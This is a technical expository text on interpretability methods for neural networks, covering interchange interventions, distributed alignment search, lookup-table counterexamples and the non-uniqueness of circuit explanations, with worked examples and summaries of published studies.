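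An IIA means little without a baseline, because a unit with no influence on the output still matches the algorithm whenever the algorithm predicts no change. In the XNOR circuit, a random swap of B1 changes the answer half the time, so such a unit scores 50%. If the circuit answered "yes" only when B1 and B2 were both 1, and all combinations were equally common, a swap of B1 would change the answer only a quarter of the time, and the same unit would score 75%. One remedy is to count only swaps for which the algorithm predicts a change.

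Intermediate scores are also ambiguous. An IIA of 90% could mean that the site carries the variable on most kinds of input but fails completely on one kind, that small errors occur on all kinds, or that the site carries a different variable that usually agrees with the named one. An average can't distinguish these cases. Beckers and colleagues proposed using the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead. This would expose a rare but serious failure, but a single bad input would determine the whole score.

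Standard IIA also compares only final outputs, whereas the equation for causal abstraction covers every variable. Suppose that in the algorithm, B affects D and D affects the output. After swapping B, a researcher should check that the units for D now hold the value that D takes in the algorithm. The output can be right even if the effect bypassed those units, and IIA would be the same either way.

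### Swapping two variables from different sources

The claim that B1 and B2 interact needs a stronger test than swapping either alone. Single swaps never produce a case where both variables differ from their base values, so a network could pass every such test and still behave quite differently when both change.

The answer for the base 0, 0, 0, 0 is "yes". The source 1, 0, 0, 0 supplies B1 = 0, and a second source, 0, 0, 1, 0, supplies B2 = 0. Either swap alone changes the answer to "no". With both swaps, d1 and d2 are both 1, y is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, and the answer is "yes" again. So the effect of each variable depends on the value of the other, as it does in the algorithm.

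The two values should come from different sources. If both came from the same source, the algorithm would predict that source's answer, and a network whose units only stored the final answer would pass the test.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes only swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right. If h1 and h2 carry B1 and nothing else that matters, we can replace their activations with those from any input that has the same value of B1. In the base run on 1, 0, 1, 1, we could take them from 0, 1, 0, 0, because the first pair differs in both inputs. The activations change from 1, 0 to 0, 1, but d1 is still 1 and y is still 0.01.

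The method makes such replacements throughout the network at once, using randomly chosen inputs. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can come from any input. The researcher then measures how much the network's average performance drops. A large drop means that the hypothesis left out something the network uses.

An interchange intervention usually gives the variable a new value and checks for a particular new answer, while causal scrubbing keeps the value the same and checks that performance doesn't drop. This makes scrubbing a good test of whether a hypothesis is complete, but a hypothesis can pass even if it attributes too much information to the activations. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 and h2 carry the exact values of x1 and x2. This is false, since both activations are 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). It still passes, because it permits swaps only between inputs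 with the same x1 and x2, and these swaps never change h1 or h2.

### An early test on language

Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to language inference in 2021. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". A program can solve such problems by working out how the matching words relate, then the phrases they form, then the whole sentences. The team looked in the network for variables like the relation between two matching phrases.

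They trained two networks. One was based on BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained on general text, and the other was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a sentence in both directions. Both got over 99% of their training examples right. On new examples, BERT scored 88.50% and the BiLSTM 46.32%.

For each variable and each plausible location in the network, the team took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and swapped activations between every pair in both directions, making about a million swaps. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicted and at least one swap changed the answer. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on such a set, regardless of the other examples. For almost every variable, BERT had a set that covered a significant share of the examples, while the BiLSTM's sets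 were much smaller.

The swaps were also more selective than probes. For the relation between the two object phrases, such as "bread" and "bread" above, probes succeeded at nearly every location, while swaps succeeded at only a few and did best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's object adjective.

These results support only a modest conclusion. The team picked out the sets after seeing which swaps worked, so they show where the algorithm fits, but it may not fit a new example. The team also tested each variable in a separate algorithm that had no other intermediate variable, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the variables combine. BERT's training data also included labels for the relations between phrases, which helped it acquire the variables. Without those labels, its accuracy on new examples fell to 54.51%.

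### Finding variables that share units

Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of units, but nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to keep its variables apart. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network decides whether two inputs are both true, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold a rotated copy of the inputs:

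- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only if both inputs are 1. Suppose h1 represents the first input, and take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. Replacing the first input with its source value makes the candidate algorithm output "true". In the network, the corresponding replacement raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

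The test fails because each unit depends on both inputs. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives x1 as the first coordinate and x2 as the second. We then swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation. This gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted.

Here the right rotation is obvious from the weights. In a trained network it isn't, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from examples:

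1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions, k, to give the variable. Start with an arbitrary rotation R.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the layer's activations, n_base and n_source.
3. Rotate both. Replace the first k coordinates of R·n_base with those of R·n_source.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the network finish.
5. Make the matching swap in the candidate algorithm and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's.
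6. Adjust R slightly to reduce the difference. Leave the network's own weights alone.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with many pairs of inputs, then calculate the IIA.

With two variables, each gets its own coordinates, whose values can come from a separate source input. The rotation loses no information and lets one unit contribute to several variables. Restricting R to rotations is important because almost any algorithm can pass the test with unrestricted non-linear maps, as a later section explains.

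### Equality relations and stored words

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned to solve hierarchical equality perfectly, even when the objects were represented by new random vectors. For the algorithm with both equality relations, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer. Searching through groups of neighbouring units gave at most 0.60, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation gave 0.73. DAS reached 0.88 with one dimension per variable, but the perfect score required eight per variable, which took up the entire layer. In that network's second layer, the best IIA was 0.57, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two relations.

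Another candidate algorithm stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the final step. Its IIA never rose above 0.55, close to chance. So DAS can't fit every variable to this network, even when the variable belongs to a correct algorithm.

Their second experiment used BERT on easier language problems, in which the premise and the hypothesis differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. A negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The candidate algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer.

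The perfect score was misleading, because the dimensions that seemed to carry the relation between the words could be split into smaller parts. The team showed this by learning a second rotation within those dimensions. One part carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was apparently storing the two words, "taxi" and "car", side by side and had not yet computed how they relate. Copying both words from a source also copies whatever relation holds between them, so the swap had the predicted effect. In the equality network, the same attempt to split off an object's identity reached an IIA of at most 0.51.

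An IIA of 1.00 can mean either that the network has computed the variable at that site or that the site holds the values from which later layers compute it. The BERT experiment is a strong reason to run the second test whenever a variable depends on several inputs.

The scores also call for caution because they are the best of three attempts, and the team measured them on the data used to train the rotation. To see how much DAS could achieve by search alone, the team ran it on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS made no progress on small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input.

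### Comparing prices

Later in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues scaled up the method. With standard DAS, the researcher has to try different values of k one at a time. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns both the rotation and the number of dimensions each variable needs. They used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits.

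They concluded that Alpaca computes two true-or-false variables, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true. If the price is $3.50 and the limits are $2 and $3, only the first variable is true, so the answer is "no". Copying the second variable from a run in which the price is below its upper limit should change the answer to "yes", even though the numbers in the base prompt stay the same.

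The study was an important step because nobody had designed or trained Alpaca for this one task, and the alignment persisted when the inputs and instructions changed. But the search covered a large space of possible alignments, because Alpaca represents each token with 4,096 numbers and a rotation in that many dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters. The result on untrained networks suggests that controls matter more at this scale than in a network with 16 units.

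### Tracking beliefs

In a more recent application, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which characters know different things. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she has no way of knowing. It was right 95.7% of the time when neither character could see what the other did, and 99% when the story said who could see whom. The team analysed only stories that the model answered correctly.

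In their candidate algorithm for the first kind of story, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup. To answer the question, it looks up the drink stored with the IDs of the character and object in the question. This gives it the drink's own ID, which it uses to retrieve the word. The team calls each retrieval a lookback, because the model stores information at an earlier word and retrieves it when needed.

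To test this, the team needed to change the IDs without changing the words. They wrote a second version of the story with its two sentences reversed, so that Carla and her coffee came first. Then they copied the model's internal state at "beer" in the reversed story to "beer" in the original, and did the same for "coffee". If these states carried only the words, the model would still answer "coffee". According to the candidate algorithm, "beer" now has the IDs that the question leads to, so the model should answer "beer". The model's answers best matched the algorithm's predictions when the team made the swap in layers 33 to 38 of the model's 80.

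The team also narrowed the intervention to a subspace of the internal state with about 14 dimensions. They found this subspace by training a mask to select the relevant directions, instead of learning a rotation as in DAS.

A further experiment checked where the IDs come from. The team again used a reversed story, this time with different drinks, and swapped the states at the characters and objects. The candidate algorithm uses each ID twice, in the record stored with the drink and in the search that the question triggers. A swap should change both, so they still match and the answer stays the same. If the team also holds the states at the drinks fixed, only the search changes, which should lead to the wrong drink.

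Prakash and colleagues found that, as predicted, the plain swap didn't change the answer to the other drink, but the same swap with the drinks held fixed did, most reliably in layers 20 to 34. Swapping a site with no influence would also have left the answer unchanged in the first test, but it would have failed the second, where the swap had to produce a specific wrong answer.

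## A lookup table and a composed circuit under the same tests

Interchange interventions should distinguish a system that computes B1 and B2 from one that only retrieves answers. We can test this by running them on a system we know is a lookup table. We did the calculations for this table ourselves, and they are short enough to check by hand.

The table solves hierarchical equality for four inputs of 0 or 1, with all sixteen combinations equally likely. It has one row for each combination, and each row stores "yes" or "no". A combination activates its row, and the table outputs the stored answer. The table's only internal state is which row is active.

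The candidate algorithm is the XNOR circuit, which answers "yes" if B1 equals B2. Pairing each of the sixteen bases with each of the sixteen sources gives 256 swaps of B1. For each swap, the algorithm predicts "yes" if the source's B1 equals the base's B2, and "no" otherwise.

### Swapping the whole row

The simplest alignment map matches B1 to the active row. To make the swap, we activate the source's row in the base run, and the table outputs the source's answer. That answer depends on the source's B1 and B2, whereas the algorithm uses the source's B1 with the base's B2. The table and the algorithm therefore agree exactly when the base and source have the same B2, which happens in 128 of the 256 swaps, giving an IIA of 50%.

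For example, suppose the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 1, 1, 0, 1. The source's row stores "no". The algorithm combines B1 = 1 from the source with B2 = 1 from the base and predicts "yes".

The row completely controls the output but does no better than a unit with no influence, because it carries B2 along with B1.

### Swapping one direction

DAS can swap part of a state, so we need to represent the active row in a form that has parts. Let the table have 16 units, one per row, with an activation of 1 for the active row and 0 for the others. An output unit takes a weighted sum of the activations, with a weight of 3 for rows that store "yes" and 1 for rows that store "no". The system answers "yes" if the sum exceeds 2.

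A linear swap keeps one part of the base's activations and takes the rest from the source. The output unit only adds, so its sum after the swap is f(base) + g(source), where f is the contribution of the kept part and g is the contribution of the swapped part.

No choice of f and g gets every swap right. Take two bases, b1 with B2 = 1 and b0 with B2 = 0, and two sources, s1 with B1 = 1 and s0 with B1 = 0. To match the algorithm on all four swaps, the system would need:

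- f(b1) + g(s1) > 2 and f(b0) + g(s0) > 2, for the two "yes" predictions
- f(b1) + g(s0) ≤ 2 and f(b0) + g(s1) ≤ 2, for the two "no" predictions

Adding the first two inequalities shows that f(b1) + f(b0) + g(s1) + g(s0) is more than 4. Adding the other two shows that the same sum is at most 4. So at least one of the four swaps must fail.

We can pair each of the eight bases that have B2 = 1 with one that has B2 = 0, and pair the sources by B1 in the same way. This divides the 256 swaps into 64 groups of four, each with at least one failure. The IIA is therefore at most 192/256, or 75%. The same argument works for any other weights and threshold.

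The table can reach this limit. Eight rows have B1 = 1, and we swap the direction in which their units all rise together. If the source has B1 = 1 and the base has B1 = 0, the swap adds 1/8 to each of these eight units. If the two values are reversed, it subtracts 1/8 from each. Four of the eight rows store "yes" and four store "no", so the output sum changes by (4 × 3 + 4 × 1)/8 = 2.

| Base's B1, B2 | Sum before | Source's B1 | Sum after | System's answer | Algorithm's answer |
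|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | yes | **no** |
| 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no | **yes** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

Six of the eight equally common cases match, so a pure lookup table can score 75%. The same score in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that the network partly computes B1, though a researcher might well read it that way.

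The limit also depends on how later layers combine the units. Suppose the next layer adds up the units for rows with B1 = 1, separately adds up those for rows with B2 = 1, and answers "yes" if the two sums differ by less than 0.5. The answers without a swap stay the same. But we can swap a direction that raises the eight units with B1 = 1 by 1/8 and lowers the other eight by 1/8. The first sum rises by 1, while the second doesn't change because four of its units rise and four fall. Every swap gives the predicted answer, so the IIA is 100%.

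This system is arguably no longer a lookup table, since it works out B1 and B2 after finding the row. If so, the test correctly indicates that the system computes these variables but wrongly locates them in the 16 units. Those units hold only the identity of the input, much as BERT's ninth layer held two words whose relation the model had not yet computed.

### Relabelling the rows

A more flexible alignment map can give each row of the plain table a new label consisting of B1, B2, A1 and A3. No information is lost, because A2 equals A1 if B1 is 1 and differs from it if B1 is 0, and B2 determines A4 from A3 in the same way. The sixteen rows therefore have sixteen different labels.

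To swap B1, we write down the base's label, replace its first entry with the source's B1, and activate the row that has the resulting label. With the base and source used above:

1. The base 1, 0, 1, 1 has the label B1 = 0, B2 = 1, A1 = 1, A3 = 1.
2. The source 1, 1, 0, 1 has B1 = 1, so the new label is 1, 1, 1, 1.
3. This label belongs to the row for the input 1, 1, 1, 1, which stores "yes".
4. The algorithm also predicts "yes".

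For every pair, the new row has the source's B1 and the base's B2 and stores the right answer for that combination, so the IIA is 100%. The table also passes the stronger test of whether the variables interact, which takes B1 and B2 from two different sources.

The swap also keeps the system in a natural state. It always activates one of the sixteen ordinary rows, whereas the linear swaps produced activations of 1/8 that no input causes. The relabelling flips A2 whenever base and source differ in B1, so the row to activate depends on the base and the source jointly, and a sum f(base) + g(source) can't express that.

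But the relabelling would work equally well for a rival algorithm. If we label the rows by whether A1 matches A3, whether A2 matches A4, and the values of A1 and A2, the table scores 100% for the regrouped circuit too. The composed network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand passes for B1 without relabelling when we swap two of its units. So the test separates the table from the composed network only once we have fixed which alignment maps to allow and how later layers read the state.

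### A real variable that fails the linear test

Allowing only linear maps leads to the opposite mistake. A network could compute B1 and B2 in separate units and then pack them into a single activation, h = B1 + 2·B2. A later layer could then set B2 to 1 if h is at least 2, subtract 2·B2 from h to recover B1, and compare the two. Such a network does compute both variables and combine them.

At the packed layer, a linear map can swap all of h or none of it. Swapping all of it gives the source's answer and swapping none of it gives the base's answer, each of which is right half the time. The composed network therefore scores 50%, lower than the lookup table. A map that unpacks h before the swap and repacks it afterwards would score 100%.

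Trained networks can also store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others on small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. When a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no linear map could give each its own direction. But Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable first choice for language models, though a failed test with one doesn't rule a variable out.

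### A circuit that computes B1 and ignores it

A lookup table has no part that computes B1. Geiger and colleagues describe a more awkward case, a circuit they call M*, which computes B1 and never uses it:

```
A1, A2          →  D1
A1, A2, A3, A4  →  D2  →  C
```

D1 is 1 if A1 matches A2, so it always equals B1, but no other variable uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2.

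A probe would recover B1 from D1 perfectly. But swapping D1 never changes the output, so the IIA is 50%, which seems to be the correct result in this case.

The next step uses a translation, Geiger and colleagues' term for a one-to-one rewriting of a system's state in terms of new variables. They let B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). The second equation holds because D2 is XNOR(B1, B2), and applying XNOR with B1 again gives back B2. To swap B1, we translate the base's state, replace B1 and translate back.

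The base 1, 0, 1, 1 has D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, which translate to B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. The source 1, 1, 0, 1 supplies B1 = 1. Translating back gives D1 = 1 and D2 = XNOR(1, 1) = 1, so C is 1 and the answer is "yes", as the algorithm predicts. In general, the swap sets D2 to XNOR(source's B1, base's B2), which is the algorithm's prediction, so the IIA is 100%.

In the original circuit, setting B1 to 1 means fixing D1 at 1 and making D2 compute XNOR(A3, A4). Setting B1 to 0 means fixing D1 at 0 and making D2 compute XOR(A3, A4). (The paper gives the first replacement for B1 = 0 instead.) The intervention rewrites the rule for D2, which is a much larger change than overwriting an activation.

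Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class C of permitted translations. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system in C. If C includes the translation above, M* implements the XNOR circuit, though they acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't *really* do so.

That intuition has a good basis in how the swap works. We can read the source's B1 from D1, which has no effect, while D2 has an effect but no separate record of B1. The translation joins them and performs the XNOR that combines B1 with B2 after the swap, a step the circuit itself never performs.

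### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A linear map can't pass the full test on M*, because the output again depends on a sum f(base) + g(source), which limits it to 75%. Swapping D1 while holding D2 − D1 fixed reaches that limit. D2 becomes its base value plus the source's D1 minus the base's D1, and counting any value above 0.5 as "yes" again gives six matches in eight.

The limit exists because B1 can push the answer either way, depending on B2. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that when a variable always pushes the output in the same direction, a linear map may pass completely. They call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with another direction that steers the output, although the model doesn't use the first to control the second.

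Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, with no outgoing weights. They then swap the direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb's number. The added neuron is 2 higher for a feminine source than for a masculine base. If the two states are otherwise alike, the swap moves the state by 1 along each neuron's axis. With the right scale, gender appears to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

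Sutter and colleagues then found such a map in Pythia-1B, an existing language model, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions. Swapping the resulting variable between sentences with masculine and feminine subjects strongly shifted the verb between singular and plural, even though verb number in English doesn't depend on the subject's gender.

Their other case is harder to dismiss because the variable is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by computing whether to carry a one. Rotations fail to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeds. We could conclude that the rotation test missed a real variable, as it would with the packed activation above.

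Sutter and colleagues argue against that reading. When they moved the model's state within the two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their answers. Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is fairly good evidence that addition doesn't depend on them, although, as they note, models can sometimes compensate for what a researcher removes.

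They also prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations, under stricter conditions. They have no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. They offer conditions that should be sufficient, such as gender and number being separate in English, but a researcher who doesn't yet know the model's algorithm may be unable to check them.

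### What memorisation leaves to find

Hierarchical equality has natural intermediate variables, even though our table doesn't compute them. Other tasks have no such variables, and in 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that a network that solves one of these tasks contains nothing that circuit analysis could interpret.

The argument came out of a study of how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The team traced the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons but couldn't explain how those layers did it. In response, they defined a pure memorisation task as one in which known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

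They then distinguished macrofeatures, which many inputs share, from microfeatures, which belong to a single input or a few closely related ones. If a macrofeature helped predict the answer, the task would allow generalisation and so wouldn't be pure memorisation. An intermediate state can therefore represent only a macrofeature that doesn't matter, such as having the first name George, or an arbitrary combination of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through the list. Such a neuron is itself a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. The only complete explanation is a list of every input with its answer.

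Any neuron in any network is a lookup table in this sense if the set of inputs is finite, including the two units for B1 in the hand-built network. But those two units also fit a shorter description, "the first pair matches", which explains how they contribute to the answer. The team argued that pure memorisation has no shorter description.

This is convincing for its definition of the task, but few real tasks meet that definition. The team also described an intermediate class, "memorisation with rules of thumb". Most English plurals end in "s", for example, but a learner has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Even the athletes' names gave some clue to their sports. Arithmetic in language models may also belong to this class. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes neurons that act as memorised heuristics, each active for a recognisable pattern of numbers. Some respond to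 both numbers and promote the result directly, while others respond to one number and pass on a feature for later layers to use. Such a model has intermediate states, but no single algorithm specifies them all.

A model can also memorise an answer without bypassing computation. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit addition and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. The models first learned to add, and by step 4,000 they correctly solved nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen the right answers to them. They memorised the wrong answers only later.

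Even then, the models still computed the correct sum. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In the second-to-last layer, it gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the last layer, it gave the memorised digit for almost all of them.

A second task tested whether memorisation depends on these intermediate results. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require identifying the mentor first. A model that had memorised a wrong answer could in principle skip that step. But when Du and colleagues removed information about the intermediate person from the model's internal state, recall of the memorised answers also got worse. They concluded that the models don't map inputs directly to the wrong labels. This limits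 the 2023 argument but doesn't refute it, because the wrong answers were exceptions to a rule the models had already learned.

Other recent work also treats retrieval and computation as mixed within one network. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that recall is a general operation of deep networks, because multiplying activations by weights can amount to retrieving stored information in proportion to the activations. On this view, a network may look up a value at one step and combine it with others at the next. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* separates weight directions that mainly support memorisation from those that support general computation, according to the curvature of the model's error with respect to the weights. The researchers could then reduce memorisation while preserving reasoning, and they found abilities on a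 spectrum between the two. Such an edit can show that an ability depends on memorised material without identifying any intermediate variable.

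## Counting every explanation in small networks

A relabelled lookup table can pass for both the XNOR circuit and its regrouped alternative, but that example used a hand-made table and a permissive alignment map. Counting the explanations that fit an ordinarily trained network requires testing every candidate, which is impossible in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test them all, and asked whether the criteria that interpretability researchers use single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They call this property identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters can be uniquely inferred from data. They found that identifiability failed at every stage of the search.

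### Two orders of search

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a pair (S, τ), where S is a circuit, the part of the network that supposedly performs the computation, and τ is an alignment map for the units in that circuit. Researchers look for such a pair in one of two orders.

The first order, "where-then-what", begins with the location. The researcher finds a circuit that behaves like the whole network, then works out what its parts compute. The study of indirect object identification went roughly this way. The criterion for the circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. The criterion for the mapping is consistency. Suppose that units with activations p feed a unit whose activation is h, and that the algorithm has a gate in the corresponding place. The mapping is consistent if

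τ(h) = gate(τ(p))

Under this definition, translating the unit's activation gives the same value as translating its inputs and then applying the gate. The definition does not require an intervention.

The second order, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and then looks for units that carry its variables. Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions this way. The criterion is an IIA of 1 for every variable.

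An explanation can therefore fail to be unique in four ways. Several circuits may reproduce the behaviour, or one circuit may have several consistent interpretations. Several algorithms may reach an IIA of 1, or one algorithm may reach it at several places in the network.

### All the explanations of exclusive or

The main example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each until it computed XOR perfectly on inputs of 0 or 1 with a little random noise added.

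They then searched the network's circuits and found 85 with no error. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations from the first order of search alone.

Part of this abundance comes from the choice of cut-off. Activations are continuous, so reading a unit as a logic gate requires deciding which activations count as 1. One hidden unit reads as "A equals B" with a cut-off of 0.151 and as "A and B" with a cut-off of 0.397. Its activation must be lowest when the inputs differ, higher when both are 0 and highest when both are 1, so only the higher cut-off separates the two equal cases. On the first reading, the rest of the network only has to negate the unit's value, while on the second it also needs another unit to distinguish "both 0" from "different".

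For the second order of search, the team tested just two candidate algorithms:

- Candidate 1: (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), where NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1.
- Candidate 2: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

They tried every subset of units as a possible location for each intermediate variable. Counting only minimal mappings, which include no superfluous units, they found 159 with an IIA of 1. Both candidates had perfect mappings in the same trained network.

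### How two algorithms can both pass

A small made-up network shows how this can happen without relabelling or rotation. Its first layer has three units:

- h1 = ReLU(A − B)
- h2 = ReLU(B − A)
- h3 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The second layer computes g1 = h1 + h2 + h3 and g2 = h3. The network outputs 1 if g1 − g2 exceeds 0.5.

| A, B | h1 | h2 | h3 | g1 | g2 | g1 − g2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
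| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For candidate 1, we map A OR B to g1 and A NAND B to g2, reading NAND as 1 when g2 is 0. With 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0 as the source, swapping g2 gives the network g1 = 1 and g2 = 0, and it outputs 1. The candidate combines OR = 1 from the base with NAND = 1 from the source and also outputs 1, although neither input produces that answer by itself. Every swap matches, including those that take the two values from different sources, because g1 − g2 exceeds 0.5 only when g1 is 1 and g2 is 0, which is the candidate's rule for outputting 1.

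For candidate 2, we map A AND NOT B to h1 and B AND NOT A to h2. The third unit, h3, adds the same amount to g1 and g2, so g1 − g2 always equals h1 + h2. This sum exceeds 0.5 when either h1 or h2 is 1, which is the candidate's rule, so every swap matches here too.

Neither candidate is a coarser version of the other, because candidate 1's intermediate variables have the same values for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while candidate 2's have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). In this network, a fuller description reconciles them, because the first layer computes candidate 2's variables and the second layer computes candidate 1's. But a researcher who tested only one candidate would see a perfect score and could easily report that candidate as the algorithm the network uses.

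### Wider networks, harder tasks and language models

Three units per layer is more than XOR needs, and the spare units give the search more candidates to test. When Méloux and colleagues increased layer width from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first order of search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks, also found that wider hidden layers greatly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

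When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks, the number of explanations fell, presumably because the tasks competed for the same units, but more than one remained. They report that this was also true when they changed the length of training and the amount of noise. In part of a larger network that classified digits, they found 3,209 circuits that met the criterion.

We can't extrapolate these counts to a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a wrong candidate has very few chances to fail. Richer tasks would eliminate more candidates, but larger networks also have far more of them. An exhaustive search is feasible only in small networks, and this search covered only explanations built from variables with two values.

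Evidence from larger models suggests that the problem persists in some form. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with identical functions in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a more limited exhaustive test, which covered every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report as responsible for a model's answer, in language models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Ablation with zeros and patching from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of explanations also depends on the intervention.

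### Which explanations conflict

Several explanations of one network need not be a problem. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, a finer description than B1 would also record which of the first two objects has the larger value when they differ. Both descriptions are true, and the finer one determines the coarser one. Philosophers of science who defend explanatory pluralism mean cases like this, as well as cases where two explanations answer different questions.

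Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and the same strategy for simplifying the network but different pairs (S, τ). This definition is broad. Two circuits that differ by one redundant unit count as incompatible, and so do two placements of the same algorithm. The count of 45,500 explanations for the XOR network therefore overstates the number of rival accounts of how it computes XOR.

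Redundant placement, where two groups of units carry the same variable, is mostly harmless. A researcher who finds only one group has still identified the right variable, but not every place the network carries it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different elements perform the same function.

Disagreement between explanations is serious when they posit different intermediate variables at the same level of detail. Candidates 1 and 2 each posit two true-or-false variables and one final gate, but their variables differ. Only this kind of disagreement undermines the inference from a passed test that the network works by computing the named variable rather than another. The result for the two XOR candidates shows that it occurs in trained networks, though the totals don't show how common it is.

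### Two inputs that are always equal

A candidate can also pass with the wrong cause. Suppose a system has two inputs, X1 and X2, which are always both 0 or both 1. An internal variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3. X2 feeds only a variable that does not affect the output.

The candidate algorithm is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before. We correctly map Y2 to X3 and Y3 to the output, but wrongly map Y1 to X2. Without interventions, the candidate and the system match on both inputs. If we set Y2 to 1 on the input (0, 0), the candidate outputs 1, and setting X3 to 1 makes the system output 1 as well. The other interventions on Y2 also match. The candidate therefore passes, even though it wrongly implies that X2 drives the output.

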